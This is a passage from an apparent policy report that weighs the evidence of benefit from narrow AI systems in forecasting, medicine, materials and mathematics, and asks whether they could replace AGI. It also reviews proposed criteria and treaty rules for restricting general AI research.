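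The US National Hurricane Center started using Google DeepMind's weather model in 2025. That October, the model was the best single guide to Hurricane Melissa's path, about level with the official forecast or slightly better, according to a National Hurricane Center presentation. A year later, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). A hurricane's strength remains difficult to predict. The centre's official intensity forecasts were much less accurate than usual in 2025 because so many storms strengthened quickly, according to ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting* (2026).

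DeepMind's model has given forecasters about one extra day on average, so a three-day forecast is now as good as a two-day forecast from earlier models, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). An extra day could greatly help a city decide whether to evacuate, but there is no good estimate of the lives it has saved. An estimate would have to compare the official forecast with the one the centre would have issued without AI. Forecasters blend several models and correct for known faults, so the gain from AI is probably smaller than the gap between DeepMind's model and any one rival.

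Evidence about people's livelihoods comes mainly from farming. Farmers who plant before the monsoon has properly arrived may lose their seed in a dry spell, and those who wait too long get a shorter growing season. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the rains would start in their area. The government's Press Information Bureau reports that 31–52% of the farmers surveyed changed how they sowed or prepared their land.

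The programme cost about $0.027 per farmer, or roughly $1 million in all, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). Four earlier randomised trials of farm weather forecasts found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer, and a fifth, of a monsoon forecast, found that families consumed 7% more food. If only one Indian farmer in a hundred gained $5 in 2025, the benefit would still be nearly twice the cost. The trials give good reason to expect that the programme was worthwhile, but they tested other forecasts in other years.

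In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), who helped design the programme, explain how an unfair comparison can exaggerate a forecast's value. They consider a part of India where the rains haven't begun by 26 June. Based on past dates alone, the chance that the rains begin in the next week is 9%, because in most years they would already have arrived. A farmer can see that they haven't, and accounting for this raises the chance to 42%. A model that forecast 42% would look impressive next to the 9% but give the farmer no new information.

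At longer lead times, the AI models alone couldn't reliably beat this better-informed baseline, so the ministry sent out a blend of two AI models and the updated historical odds. One week ahead, the blend's Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened) was about 15% better than the baseline's.

### A screening trial and a lung drug

The best-designed test of a narrow medical system is a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an AI program gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

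Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and false alarms did not increase. In earlier results, AI had reduced their reading workload by 44%, a gain for a health service short of radiologists.

The benefit to the women is less certain. The percentages come from these counts, for groups of almost equal size:

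| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that came to light between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between then and the next screening, a 12% reduction that could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others may have grown so slowly that they would never have done harm, in which case those women had treatment they didn't need. Only a longer follow-up can show how many there were of each kind. The trial gives strong evidence, though, that AI can save radiologists a lot of time without making screening worse.

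Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to choose the protein to target and another to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the margins of error overlapped. In September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if the trial succeeds.

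Rentosertib's social value depends partly on how much the AI added. Insilico says it took 18 months, rather than the more usual several years, to get from choosing the protein to having a molecule ready for safety studies. Testing the drug in patients still takes as long as it did before. For other drugs, it isn't clear whether the discovery should be attributed to AI. No AI-discovered drug had full US approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), and the closest to approval, a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, came from physics simulations combined with machine learning.

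Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, expects AI to improve drug development moderately. According to Hindustan Times, he thinks that within a decade AI could cut average development time from 12 years to about eight. He also hopes it will raise the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval from 8% to 12%. That would mean 50% more approved drugs from the same number of trials, though 88% would still fail.

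### The dispute over GNoME's crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, which it described as equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. The company considered 381,000 of them the most stable and so the best candidates to make in a laboratory. A crystal counts as stable here if, according to a quantum-mechanical calculation, it wouldn't lower its energy by breaking up into other known materials. Better crystals could improve batteries, solar cells and computer chips.

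Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the 381,000 compounds and published their criticism in 2024. They found scant evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the 381,000 were small variations on known materials, and more than 18,000 contained radioactive elements so scarce that a practical use is hard to imagine. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling compounds "materials" when nobody had made them or found a use for them.

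GNoME's developers pointed out that other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is good evidence that the predictions are often physically right, but it isn't evidence of benefit, since those scientists worked without GNoME's help.

A second dispute concerned A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley whose results appeared alongside GNoME's. Its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They thought that in about two-thirds of the reported successes, the robot had probably made a known compound with randomly mixed atoms instead of the predicted compound with ordered atoms. A-Lab's leaders replied that their aim was to show what a robot could do unaided, and Google DeepMind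 stood by its GNoME paper.

Despite the critics' objections, GNoME's long list of plausible crystals can still save a chemist time, and some of the crystals may prove useful. But the number of predictions is very weak evidence of benefit until somebody makes the materials and tests them.

### Why narrow systems can be dangerous

Some dangers, such as people losing control of an AI system, depend on broad abilities, but others don't. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert with bad intentions could do enormous damage with a model that is powerful only in biology. Much biological work has dual use, meaning that it can be used for both good and harm. A model that helps design a vaccine has to represent something about how viruses work, and somebody could try to misuse that.

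The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, released the genome model Evo 2 with several partners in February 2025. They trained it on more than nine trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. It can help judge whether a mutation is harmful, and it was over 90% accurate in tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. To reduce the risk of misuse, the developers left out of the training data all viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Their tests confirmed that Evo 2 was poor at predicting such viruses.

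This precaution also makes Evo 2 less useful to people developing vaccines and antiviral drugs. It offers only partial protection, because anyone can download the model and train it further, and other researchers have found that this can restore some of the missing ability. Google DeepMind made a similar choice when it left viral proteins out of AlphaFold's database, for safety reasons according to Hill and Stein. Other scientists have since used public software to predict the structures of many of these proteins for medical research. Leaving data out can delay misuse and make it harder, but once a model is public, its developers can't control what others add.

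Nobody knows how large the danger is. Turning a model's prediction into a weapon would still take materials, equipment and laboratory skill, but the potential harm is so great that even a tiny probability matters. Suppose a model adds one in a million to the yearly chance of an epidemic that would kill ten million people. The expected harm is ten deaths a year, which the benefits of a useful medical model could easily outweigh. If the model adds one in ten thousand instead, the expected harm is a thousand deaths a year, which may outweigh the benefits. Assessors have no data that would let them choose confidently between these two estimates.

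General AI can also make a narrow tool more dangerous. Most biological models are hard for untrained people to use, which limits how many people could misuse them. This barrier falls as AI agents learn to operate specialist software, so a risk assessment made when a tool was released may be out of date two years later.

People disagree about the intended uses of surveillance and weapons systems as well as their misuse. Face recognition can find a missing child or pick out protesters in a crowd. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a US military programme that used Google's image recognition to label objects in drone footage. Supporters thought that better identification would protect soldiers and civilians, while the employees did not want to take part in what they called the business of war. Google did not renew the contract. Greater accuracy would not have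 settled the argument, because some opponents would have considered a more accurate system worse.

### Who decides what counts as a benefit

Aitken and colleagues would let farmers judge the value of a forecast. They argue that a forecast has probably helped farmers if they understand it and change their plans because of it, even if their harvest is smaller. For example, a family with no other income may reasonably choose drought-resistant seed that yields less in a normal year, though a researcher who measured only profits would record this as a failure.

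The same test would fail for surveillance. Police who change their plans because of face recognition evidently find it useful, but the people they watch may be worse off. Users' choices are a good guide to social value only when the users also bear most of the consequences, as farmers do.

In practice the decision often falls to whoever is in charge at the time. Insilico can't sell rentosertib until regulators have examined the results of large trials. The Arc Institute needed no comparable permission to release Evo 2. The model's developers and the experts they consulted decided which viruses to leave out of its training data. They may well have chosen wisely, but the public, which bears much of the risk, had no say.

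Reasonable people can disagree about a system's benefits and harms in three ways. They may disagree about facts, such as whether AI screening will prevent deaths, and further research can help with that. They may agree on the facts but give them different weight. A biologist may value understanding how fish eggs recognise sperm for its own sake, while a patient group may give AlphaFold little credit until it leads to a treatment, but they disagree only about how much good AlphaFold does. They may also disagree about whether an effect is a benefit or a harm, as with weapons. Averaging those two views would produce a number that nobody believes, so an assessor should give both verdicts and say which moral judgement each depends on.

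Such deep disagreement is less common than the general debate about values might suggest. Hardly anyone objects to earlier hurricane warnings or better planting dates. The main doubt about most scientific projects is whether they will produce the promised benefit.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can test a project's claims of benefit by asking:

- **What would people use otherwise?** The right comparison is the best practice already available, such as two radiologists or a blend of weather models. Beating an obsolete method proves little.
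- **Does the claim go further than the evidence?** "This will transform medicine" is a claim about patients. If the evidence is a benchmark score, the claim is a forecast and needs a probability.
- **What exactly does the headline number count?** Users, predictions and citations are easy to count, but none of them is a benefit in itself.
- **Could the users explain the result?** Better-funded or more talented people often adopt new tools first. A randomised trial rules this out, and a comparison of the same people before and after adoption helps a little.
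- **Who did the measuring, and who paid?** A developer's money doesn't make a study wrong, but it is a reason to look for a second one and to check which findings the developer chose to quote.
- **How much of the result is due to AI?** A drug may owe more to older simulation software or to the chemists who refined it.
- **What still has to happen before anyone gains?** If a project speeds up a step that was never the bottleneck, the benefit may be small or late.
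- **What is the worst plausible misuse, and can the developer still prevent it after release?** A company can shut down an online service, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded.
- **Who bears the harm, and would they call the purpose good?** If they wouldn't, the developer's estimate of social value leaves out the people with most to lose.

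## Whether narrow systems can replace general ones in science

Some opponents of AGI think that narrow systems, such as AlphaFold and the AI weather models, could provide most of what people hope to get from AGI. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the benefits people want from AGI come from solving specific problems, such as curing a disease or finding a better battery material.
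2. Narrow systems can solve those problems.
3. Developers can build these systems without bringing AGI nearer.
4. People would therefore lose little by forgoing AGI.

Karl von Wendt makes the simplest argument for narrow systems. He points out that people have always built machines for fairly narrow purposes, such as cars that can't fly, and have still transformed the world with them. He expects many specialised AIs, working with one another and with people, to achieve almost anything, including inventing new technologies. He concedes that they couldn't match a superintelligence that shared human values, and that they might cost more to build than a single general system, but he considers them much safer.

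### Tool AI and comprehensive AI services

Aguirre's proposal is less strict. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he recommends "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for their own ends. He would rule out systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Besides narrow systems, this would allow a very capable general model that only answers questions, as well as general systems that are no better than people, so much of what he calls tool AI isn't narrow.

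If a tool acts by itself, Aguirre wants its makers to guarantee limits on what it can do. They would have to state the probability of failure and justify the figure, as engineers do for other safety-critical machines. The strongest justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that people can always switch the system off. When he wrote, such proofs were practical only for short programs and simple properties, but he hoped AI would make them practical for longer programs.

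Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this a real drawback. He accepts the delay because people could still build AGI later, once they can do so safely, but might not get a second chance if they rush. He adds that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits after a delay. This is doubtful if the delay is long, since about 60 million people die each year, and Barnett and others who favour faster progress would challenge him on it.

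In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler had already worked out a more technical alternative to AGI, which he calls comprehensive AI services. A service is a bounded task that a system performs for a client. A translation service, for instance, takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. It might know more history, chemistry and psychology than any person, because such knowledge improves translations, and still only translate.

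Drexler separates performing a service from developing it. A translation program, for example, doesn't need any machinery for building AI. Someone who wants a new service uses a development service, which identifies what the client needs, then designs, tests and upgrades a system to provide it. He treats general intelligence as the ability to keep developing new services, and no single program has to contain all of that ability. Drexler concludes that a self-modifying AGI agent would offer little that these services couldn't.

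This is an argument against putting every ability into one agent, not against having the abilities. Drexler treats "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" as equivalent to "general" in AGI. If AGI means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, a complete set of services would be AGI. Drexler's model may reassure someone who fears a single agent with its own goals, but it offers much less to someone who fears mass unemployment or misuse, because the services could lead to both.

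### Whether medicine needs better tools or more workers

A participant in an online debate about AlphaFold raised a good objection to the premise that benefits come from solving specific problems. The participant expected general digital workers, able to replace people in many jobs, to do far more for health than AlphaFold. The participant argued that extra spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because scanners also depend on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. For the same reason, better medical AI alone would be unlikely to cure cancer. The participant added that general workers are risky because they are so useful, so nobody can remove the danger and keep all the benefit.

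The objection is right that progress in medicine takes an enormous amount of varied work, much of which nobody would call solving a scientific problem. Drexler could reply that each job can become a separate service, but somebody has to build each service, and most office jobs have no dataset like the Protein Data Bank for training one. Von Wendt's concession about cost may therefore be a large concession.

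The helium example also shows the limits of digital workers. They might design a liquefaction plant and order the parts, but they couldn't weld the pipes, and they couldn't make patients in a trial respond sooner. How much AGI would add to medicine depends on how much of the time before a drug's approval is spent on desk work rather than on experiments and construction.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

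Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect tool AIs to become agents, one of them economic. If a person's part in a process takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A share-trading firm whose human checks account for half the delay can at best double its speed while it keeps them, so it will lose to a firm that removes them.

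The other reason is that agents may be more capable. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and when to run another program. An agent can also imitate a tool by doing nothing except answering, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. Developers have moved in the direction Gwern expected. Companies are making their models more agentic because customers want it and it makes business sense, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*

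The economic pressure to remove people from the process is weaker in laboratory science than in share trading. If a biologist spends a day considering a predicted structure before a six-month experiment, removing the biologist would save less than 1% of the time. In mathematics and programming there is often no experiment to wait for, so people quickly become the slowest part.

Gwern's argument is also about autonomy, not generality. An agent can be narrow, as a driverless car is, so the argument is a stronger objection to Aguirre's question-answering models, which lack only autonomy, than to von Wendt's specialised systems.

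### Services that automate AI research

Drexler himself gives the best objection to the premise that narrow systems can be developed without bringing AGI closer. He reasons that advances in AI will help automate every kind of human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do by hand. His examples from 2017 include programs that searched for better neural network designs and training algorithms. Each did one job, and none was an agent with broad goals.

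Drexler saw this as an attraction, since AI could improve very quickly without any system that rewrites itself. It is a problem for someone who wants to avoid AGI, because a collection of narrow tools could still lead to it. Drexler grants that advanced services would make AGI agents easier to build and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He expects somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevent it, though he hopes AI-based security would by then make it less threatening.

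The premise holds if it excludes systems that do AI research, such as tools for designing neural networks. It still covers protein predictors and weather models. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that automating AI research is among the most valuable things a developer can do with AI, so the exclusion would be hard to maintain in practice.

### From AlphaProof to general models in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of whether narrow systems can solve the problems people care about, because a specialised system, AlphaProof, led the field as recently as 2024. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean. A neural network suggests the next step, a search explores the promising steps, and Lean checks the result. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on about 80 million formal statements, according to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), rewarding it when Lean accepted a proof. At the 2024 International Mathematical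 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the programs took up to three days on a single problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

AlphaProof, the leading narrow system in mathematics, depended on general AI. It is narrow because it can produce only Lean proofs, but Google DeepMind obtained AlphaProof's training statements by fine-tuning Gemini, a general model, to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean.

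A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard, writing their proofs in English within the contest's time limits. OpenAI said it hadn't built its model for the Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reports that OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest.

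The table follows Liu's (2026) history in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* and adds the kind of system that produced each result.

| Date | Result | System | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Olympiad silver-medal standard | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised |
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold-medal standard | OpenAI reasoning model; Gemini Deep Think | General |
| January 2026 | Several minor problems posed by Paul Erdős | GPT-5.2 Pro, with the prover Aristotle writing the Lean versions | General model plus specialised prover |
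| February 2026 | Four more open Erdős problems | Aletheia, an agent that runs on Gemini Deep Think | General model in mathematical software |
| May 2026 | Erdős's unit distance conjecture disproved | Internal OpenAI model | General |
| July 2026 | Jacobian conjecture, about reversing polynomial maps, disproved in three or more dimensions | Claude Fable 5, with the mathematician Levent Alpöge | General, with an expert |
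| August 2026 | Ten open problems in mathematics and computer science | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | General |
| September 2026 | Equations of fluid flow shown to break down under an outside force | Many agents running on an internal OpenAI model | Probably general |
| October 2026 | 372 families of results | The same internal OpenAI model | Probably general |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, proved | Internal version of Claude, with Alpöge | General, with an expert |

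The classifications rest on what the developers disclosed. OpenAI (2026) is clearest about the unit distance result, which it says came from a general-purpose model and not from one trained specifically for mathematics or given software for searching through proof strategies. In an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI described Astra as its next major model and put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. OpenAI called the model behind the October results an internal frontier model, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), but that description doesn't exclude extra training in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that this model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and that its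 successes included 90 of one list's top 500 open problems.

The Riemann proof also depended on an expert. In a letter reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the work towards the right counterpart of that setting. Claude then did most of the remaining work and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The result is evidence of what a general model and a leading number theorist can do together.

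### How much of the success is due to generality

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős found a grid with slightly more than n such pairs and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. His construction relies on the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. OpenAI's model replaced them with number systems that have richer symmetries. It proved that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

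The model had to connect elementary geometry with advanced number theory, so breadth within mathematics clearly helped. The proof did not require knowing how to plan a journey or summarise a contract. A system restricted to mathematics might have found the same argument, but nobody has tested this by giving such a system as much money and computing power as general models receive.

In a smaller comparison, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave general models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, with simple tools and up to $50 for each conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them. AlphaProof Nexus, an elaborate Google DeepMind system in which Gemini can use AlphaProof for parts of a proof, had settled 9% at a similar cost per success. Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the version of Gemini in Nexus, which may explain some of the gap.

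*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing systems that use the same model. The team's own software only lets a model write Lean, see the errors and try again. On five open Erdős problems, it did better than the full AlphaProof Nexus for less money. The team also tested general models on 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. AlphaProof had solved 50 of these. DeepSeek V4 Flash matched that with a spending limit of about 30 cents per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.

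Specialised software can still help a general model. Liu describes Danus, which organises copies of GPT-5.5 like a research group with a shared store of checked facts. In about five days it solved a combinatorics problem that GPT-5.5 Pro alone had failed to solve. But a campaigner can't count Danus as a success for narrow AI, since all its mathematical ability comes from a general model. Lean, which isn't AI, is even more important than Danus, because nobody could check the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof by hand.

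Mathematics therefore counts against the premise that narrow systems are enough, though it doesn't refute it. It also counts against the premise that building them doesn't bring AGI closer. A system that read the whole mathematical literature would be a powerful language model, and the experiments by Huan and colleagues suggest that training it to reason about mathematics would also improve its programming and science. After the Riemann proof, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that the methods would generalise to anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Even if that is right, an opponent of AGI would still have reason to worry, because so much AI research consists of coding.

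### Where specialised models still lead

Specialised models have kept their lead in weather forecasting, partly because the data are large grids of numbers. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts 227 quantities, such as the wind and temperature at various heights, at each of about a million points around the globe. That is about 235 million numbers for a single moment. A language model writing 100 numbers a second would take 27 days to produce them, whereas GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

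Protein structure prediction is similar. Models predict precise coordinates, learn from the Protein Data Bank and can be tested against new measurements. A general agent that needs a protein's structure works best by running AlphaFold or a competing system.

Narrow systems are likely to work well in any field with plentiful measurements, a fixed form of answer and an agreed score. Many scientific tasks have none of these. For example, there is no large archive of research questions scored by how fruitful they turned out to be, so nobody can train a narrow system like AlphaFold to choose them.

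General models have also begun to write specialised ones. In 2025 Google researchers described a system in which Gemini improves scientific programs, much as it does in AlphaEvolve. The system produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States better than the official combined forecast. This is close to Drexler's development service. The forecasting models are narrow, but without general models people would have to write the next ones themselves.

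### General systems as research assistants

Google introduced its AI co-scientist in February 2025 to help with the less structured parts of research. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. Several agents running on Gemini propose hypotheses, criticise them as a reviewer would, compare them in a tournament and combine or improve the winners. The scientist decides which hypotheses to test.

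José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question they had already answered but whose answer they had not published. Within two days, its top suggestion matched their finding that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses and uses them to enter new hosts. The system had access to a 2023 paper by the same team that described part of the mechanism, which makes the result less surprising than it first appeared. Penadés said that the parts of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together.

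Gary Peltz at Stanford used the co-scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Drugs for two of the three targets it suggested reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue, while the two drugs Peltz chose himself did not. Five drugs are too few to show that the system's suggestions are better than an expert's choices, and drugs that work in laboratory-grown tissue may not work in patients.

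Kevin Weil of OpenAI values such assistants because they can draw analogies from unrelated fields. The Decoder reported him saying that a scientist can always find one collaborator in a neighbouring field but would struggle to find a thousand across a thousand fields. General models are also starting to do practical laboratory work. OpenAI and Molecule.one used GPT-5.4 in a nearly autonomous AI chemist that improved a reaction used to make drugs.

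Narrow programs can replace general ones for some of this work. TxGNN, a neural network from Harvard, only ranks existing drugs as possible treatments for about 17,000 diseases. It might well have been useful to Peltz, but it could not have helped Penadés, whose question did not involve choosing a drug. No developer would have built a narrow system for that question in advance.

### What forgoing general systems would cost in each field

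Science would lose far more by giving up general models altogether than by giving up only future improvements to them. Aguirre would let people keep general models about as capable as those he knew in 2025, and a moratorium on AGI need not remove any existing model. People could also still get more from old models by spending more. Adamczewski found that each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures solved by roughly ten percentage points.

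Even a complete ban on general models would do little harm to weather forecasting and protein structure prediction at first, because the best systems in both fields are already narrow. The harm would come later, when researchers had to improve those systems without general models to write and test code.

Mathematicians would lose the most results without general models, since they would probably still be waiting for nearly everything that AI proved in 2026. A human proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be on its way. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a draft of more than 900 pages, though he says it still has problems. Losing the AI proofs would matter less in practice than their fame suggests. The new matrix multiplication method, for example, is too slow to use. Software verification is an exception, because better provers could supply the guarantees that Aguirre wants for tool AI.

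The loss from forgoing general systems is hardest to estimate in biology and medicine, where it could also be by far the largest. Narrow systems can predict structures, read scans and propose molecules, but general ones may be better at choosing what to investigate and at the routine work around a discovery. So far, the evidence for general systems is a few promising laboratory results.

Suppose that with general AI, treatments that save 100,000 lives a year would arrive two years sooner. Forgoing it would then mean 200,000 more deaths. In a world of about eight billion people, a delay that lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 40,000 would still save more lives than it lost, on average. If general AI would instead prevent a tenth of all deaths two years sooner, forgoing it would mean about 12 million more deaths, and the delay would have to lower the chance by about one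 in 670. People who think general AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone, and that waiting would greatly reduce that chance, can accept either loss. Those who think the chance is far lower, or doubt that waiting would help, may find even the smaller loss too great.

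## Sorting eight projects, and the cost of mistakes

Someone who would accept some of these losses but not all of them has to judge projects one at a time. The three criteria are easier to apply in a fixed order:

1. **Choose what to assess.** Decide whether the question is about a system, a method, a team or a company, and which decision depends on the answer.
2. **Test its range.** Find out whether the system does useful work in several unrelated fields or only in one.
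3. **Check the five spillover routes.** Estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive because of the project.
4. **Look for the good it does.** Find the strongest evidence of benefit, and compare the project with what people would use otherwise.
5. **Look for the harm it can do.** Describe the worst plausible misuse or failure, and whether the developer could still stop it after release.
6. **State a confidence level.** Name at least one fact that would change the verdict.

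The assessor checks range before spillover because range is quicker to test and suggests how a project could speed up general AI. A model that reads and writes ordinary language can usually help with AI research, while a model that outputs atomic positions can't. Projects with a narrow range still need a spillover check, since a program that only arranges chip components may speed up general AI. Estimating spillover before reading about benefits also helps, because an assessor who has just learned how many cancers a program found may be tempted to rush the rest of the assessment.

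### Criteria that others have proposed

Several people have proposed simpler tests. One online essay judges general AI capabilities by whether they help to connect knowledge. Its author thinks civilisation is on an unsustainable path because companies and governments make decisions without knowing how those decisions affect other people and animals. In the author's view, capabilities that tie decisions to such knowledge would probably do good, and those that only speed up existing business would probably do harm. But the author can't place language models on either side, because companies use them both to map knowledge and to automate routine work. The essay leaves narrow applications to case-by-case judgement, so it offers little guidance on AlphaFold or Evo 2.

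In *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech*, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the chance that humanity won't survive AI at about 85%. He attributes 35 percentage points of this to losing control of an early AGI, and the other 50 to a later period in which automated industries gradually stop needing people. He therefore wants to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. His own company uses AI to help patients prepare for doctors' appointments. He thinks avoiding such work for fear of "feeding" the AI industry is too strict.

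Critch's test gives sensible answers for breast screening, which serves people, and for AI chips, which serve machines. It works less well for AlphaEvolve, which has sped up both Gemini's training and molecular simulations. A hospital chatbot would also pass the test, even though its fees help pay for the next general model.

A ban could instead depend on what researchers intend. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) considers making it illegal to pay someone for a job whose description explicitly mentions making AGI. Courts already judge intent, for example when deciding whether a killing was murder, so such a law might not be impossibly vague. According to a comment on *defining alignment research*, researchers can judge their own motives much more easily than the long-term impact of their work.

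Developers' motives are a poor guide to whether their work will spill over into general AI. A test of intentions would have flagged AlphaGo, whose makers wanted general AI, but missed the transformer, whose inventors were working on translation. It would also have to classify projects at laboratories that say they are building a general scientific assistant and not an agent. Such assistants would count as AGI under the 2024 essay, so the ban could cover Google's AI co-scientist or its successors.

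Other proposals are based on particular dangerous abilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It argues that AGI is too vague a threshold for policy, because a system that can't fold clothes could fail to qualify as AGI and still threaten national security.

The philosopher William MacAskill sorts AI applications into three groups in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He would limit AI that can automate machine learning research or chip design, or help produce engineered pathogens. He would permit AI that is generally useful, such as cancer screening, and encourage AI that helps people deal with the risks from other AI, such as forecasting tools. His limits would apply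 only to training runs above a high threshold of computing power. This makes them easier to enforce, because inspectors would have only a handful of companies to watch, but they would miss a small program like AlphaChip. MacAskill also warns that third parties might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one.

The test in *Bounded AI might be viable* is whether anyone can justify an upper limit on what a system can do. A limit is easy to defend for AlphaFold because its output has a fixed form, whereas nobody can list everything an agent running on Gemini might do. But AlphaChip would also pass this test, because its abilities are fully bounded.

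### Drafting a treaty that spares narrow research

The most detailed list is in a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They would permit and encourage research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, provided that it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. They would restrict:

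- methods that make general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train
- ways of training models outside monitored sites
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

They include research because better algorithms would otherwise cancel out any limit on computing power. They cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year, and that the transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate.

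*Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is a stricter version of the same rule. It restricts any improvement in the efficiency of the most advanced models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, with no exemption for specific applications. Only the strict version would restrict AlphaEvolve's 1% cut to Gemini's training time, because the saving isn't dramatic. Both versions would restrict AlphaChip's work on AI chips, however narrow the program is. A companion rule, *Article IV*, would let two-thirds of a governing council exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the limits on training.

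Neither version explains how to recognise research that advances general abilities. In an online discussion of the draft, one reader suggested several tests, calling them bad ideas meant to prompt better ones. A reply conceded that the drafters didn't yet have good answers. Four of the suggestions are specific enough to try on real projects:

| Suggested rule | AlphaFold | AlphaEvolve | AlphaChip |
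|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a system if it works well when others copy it into another field | Allowed | Banned | Probably allowed |
| Require proof that the system fails without its specialist knowledge | Allowed | Banned | Probably allowed |
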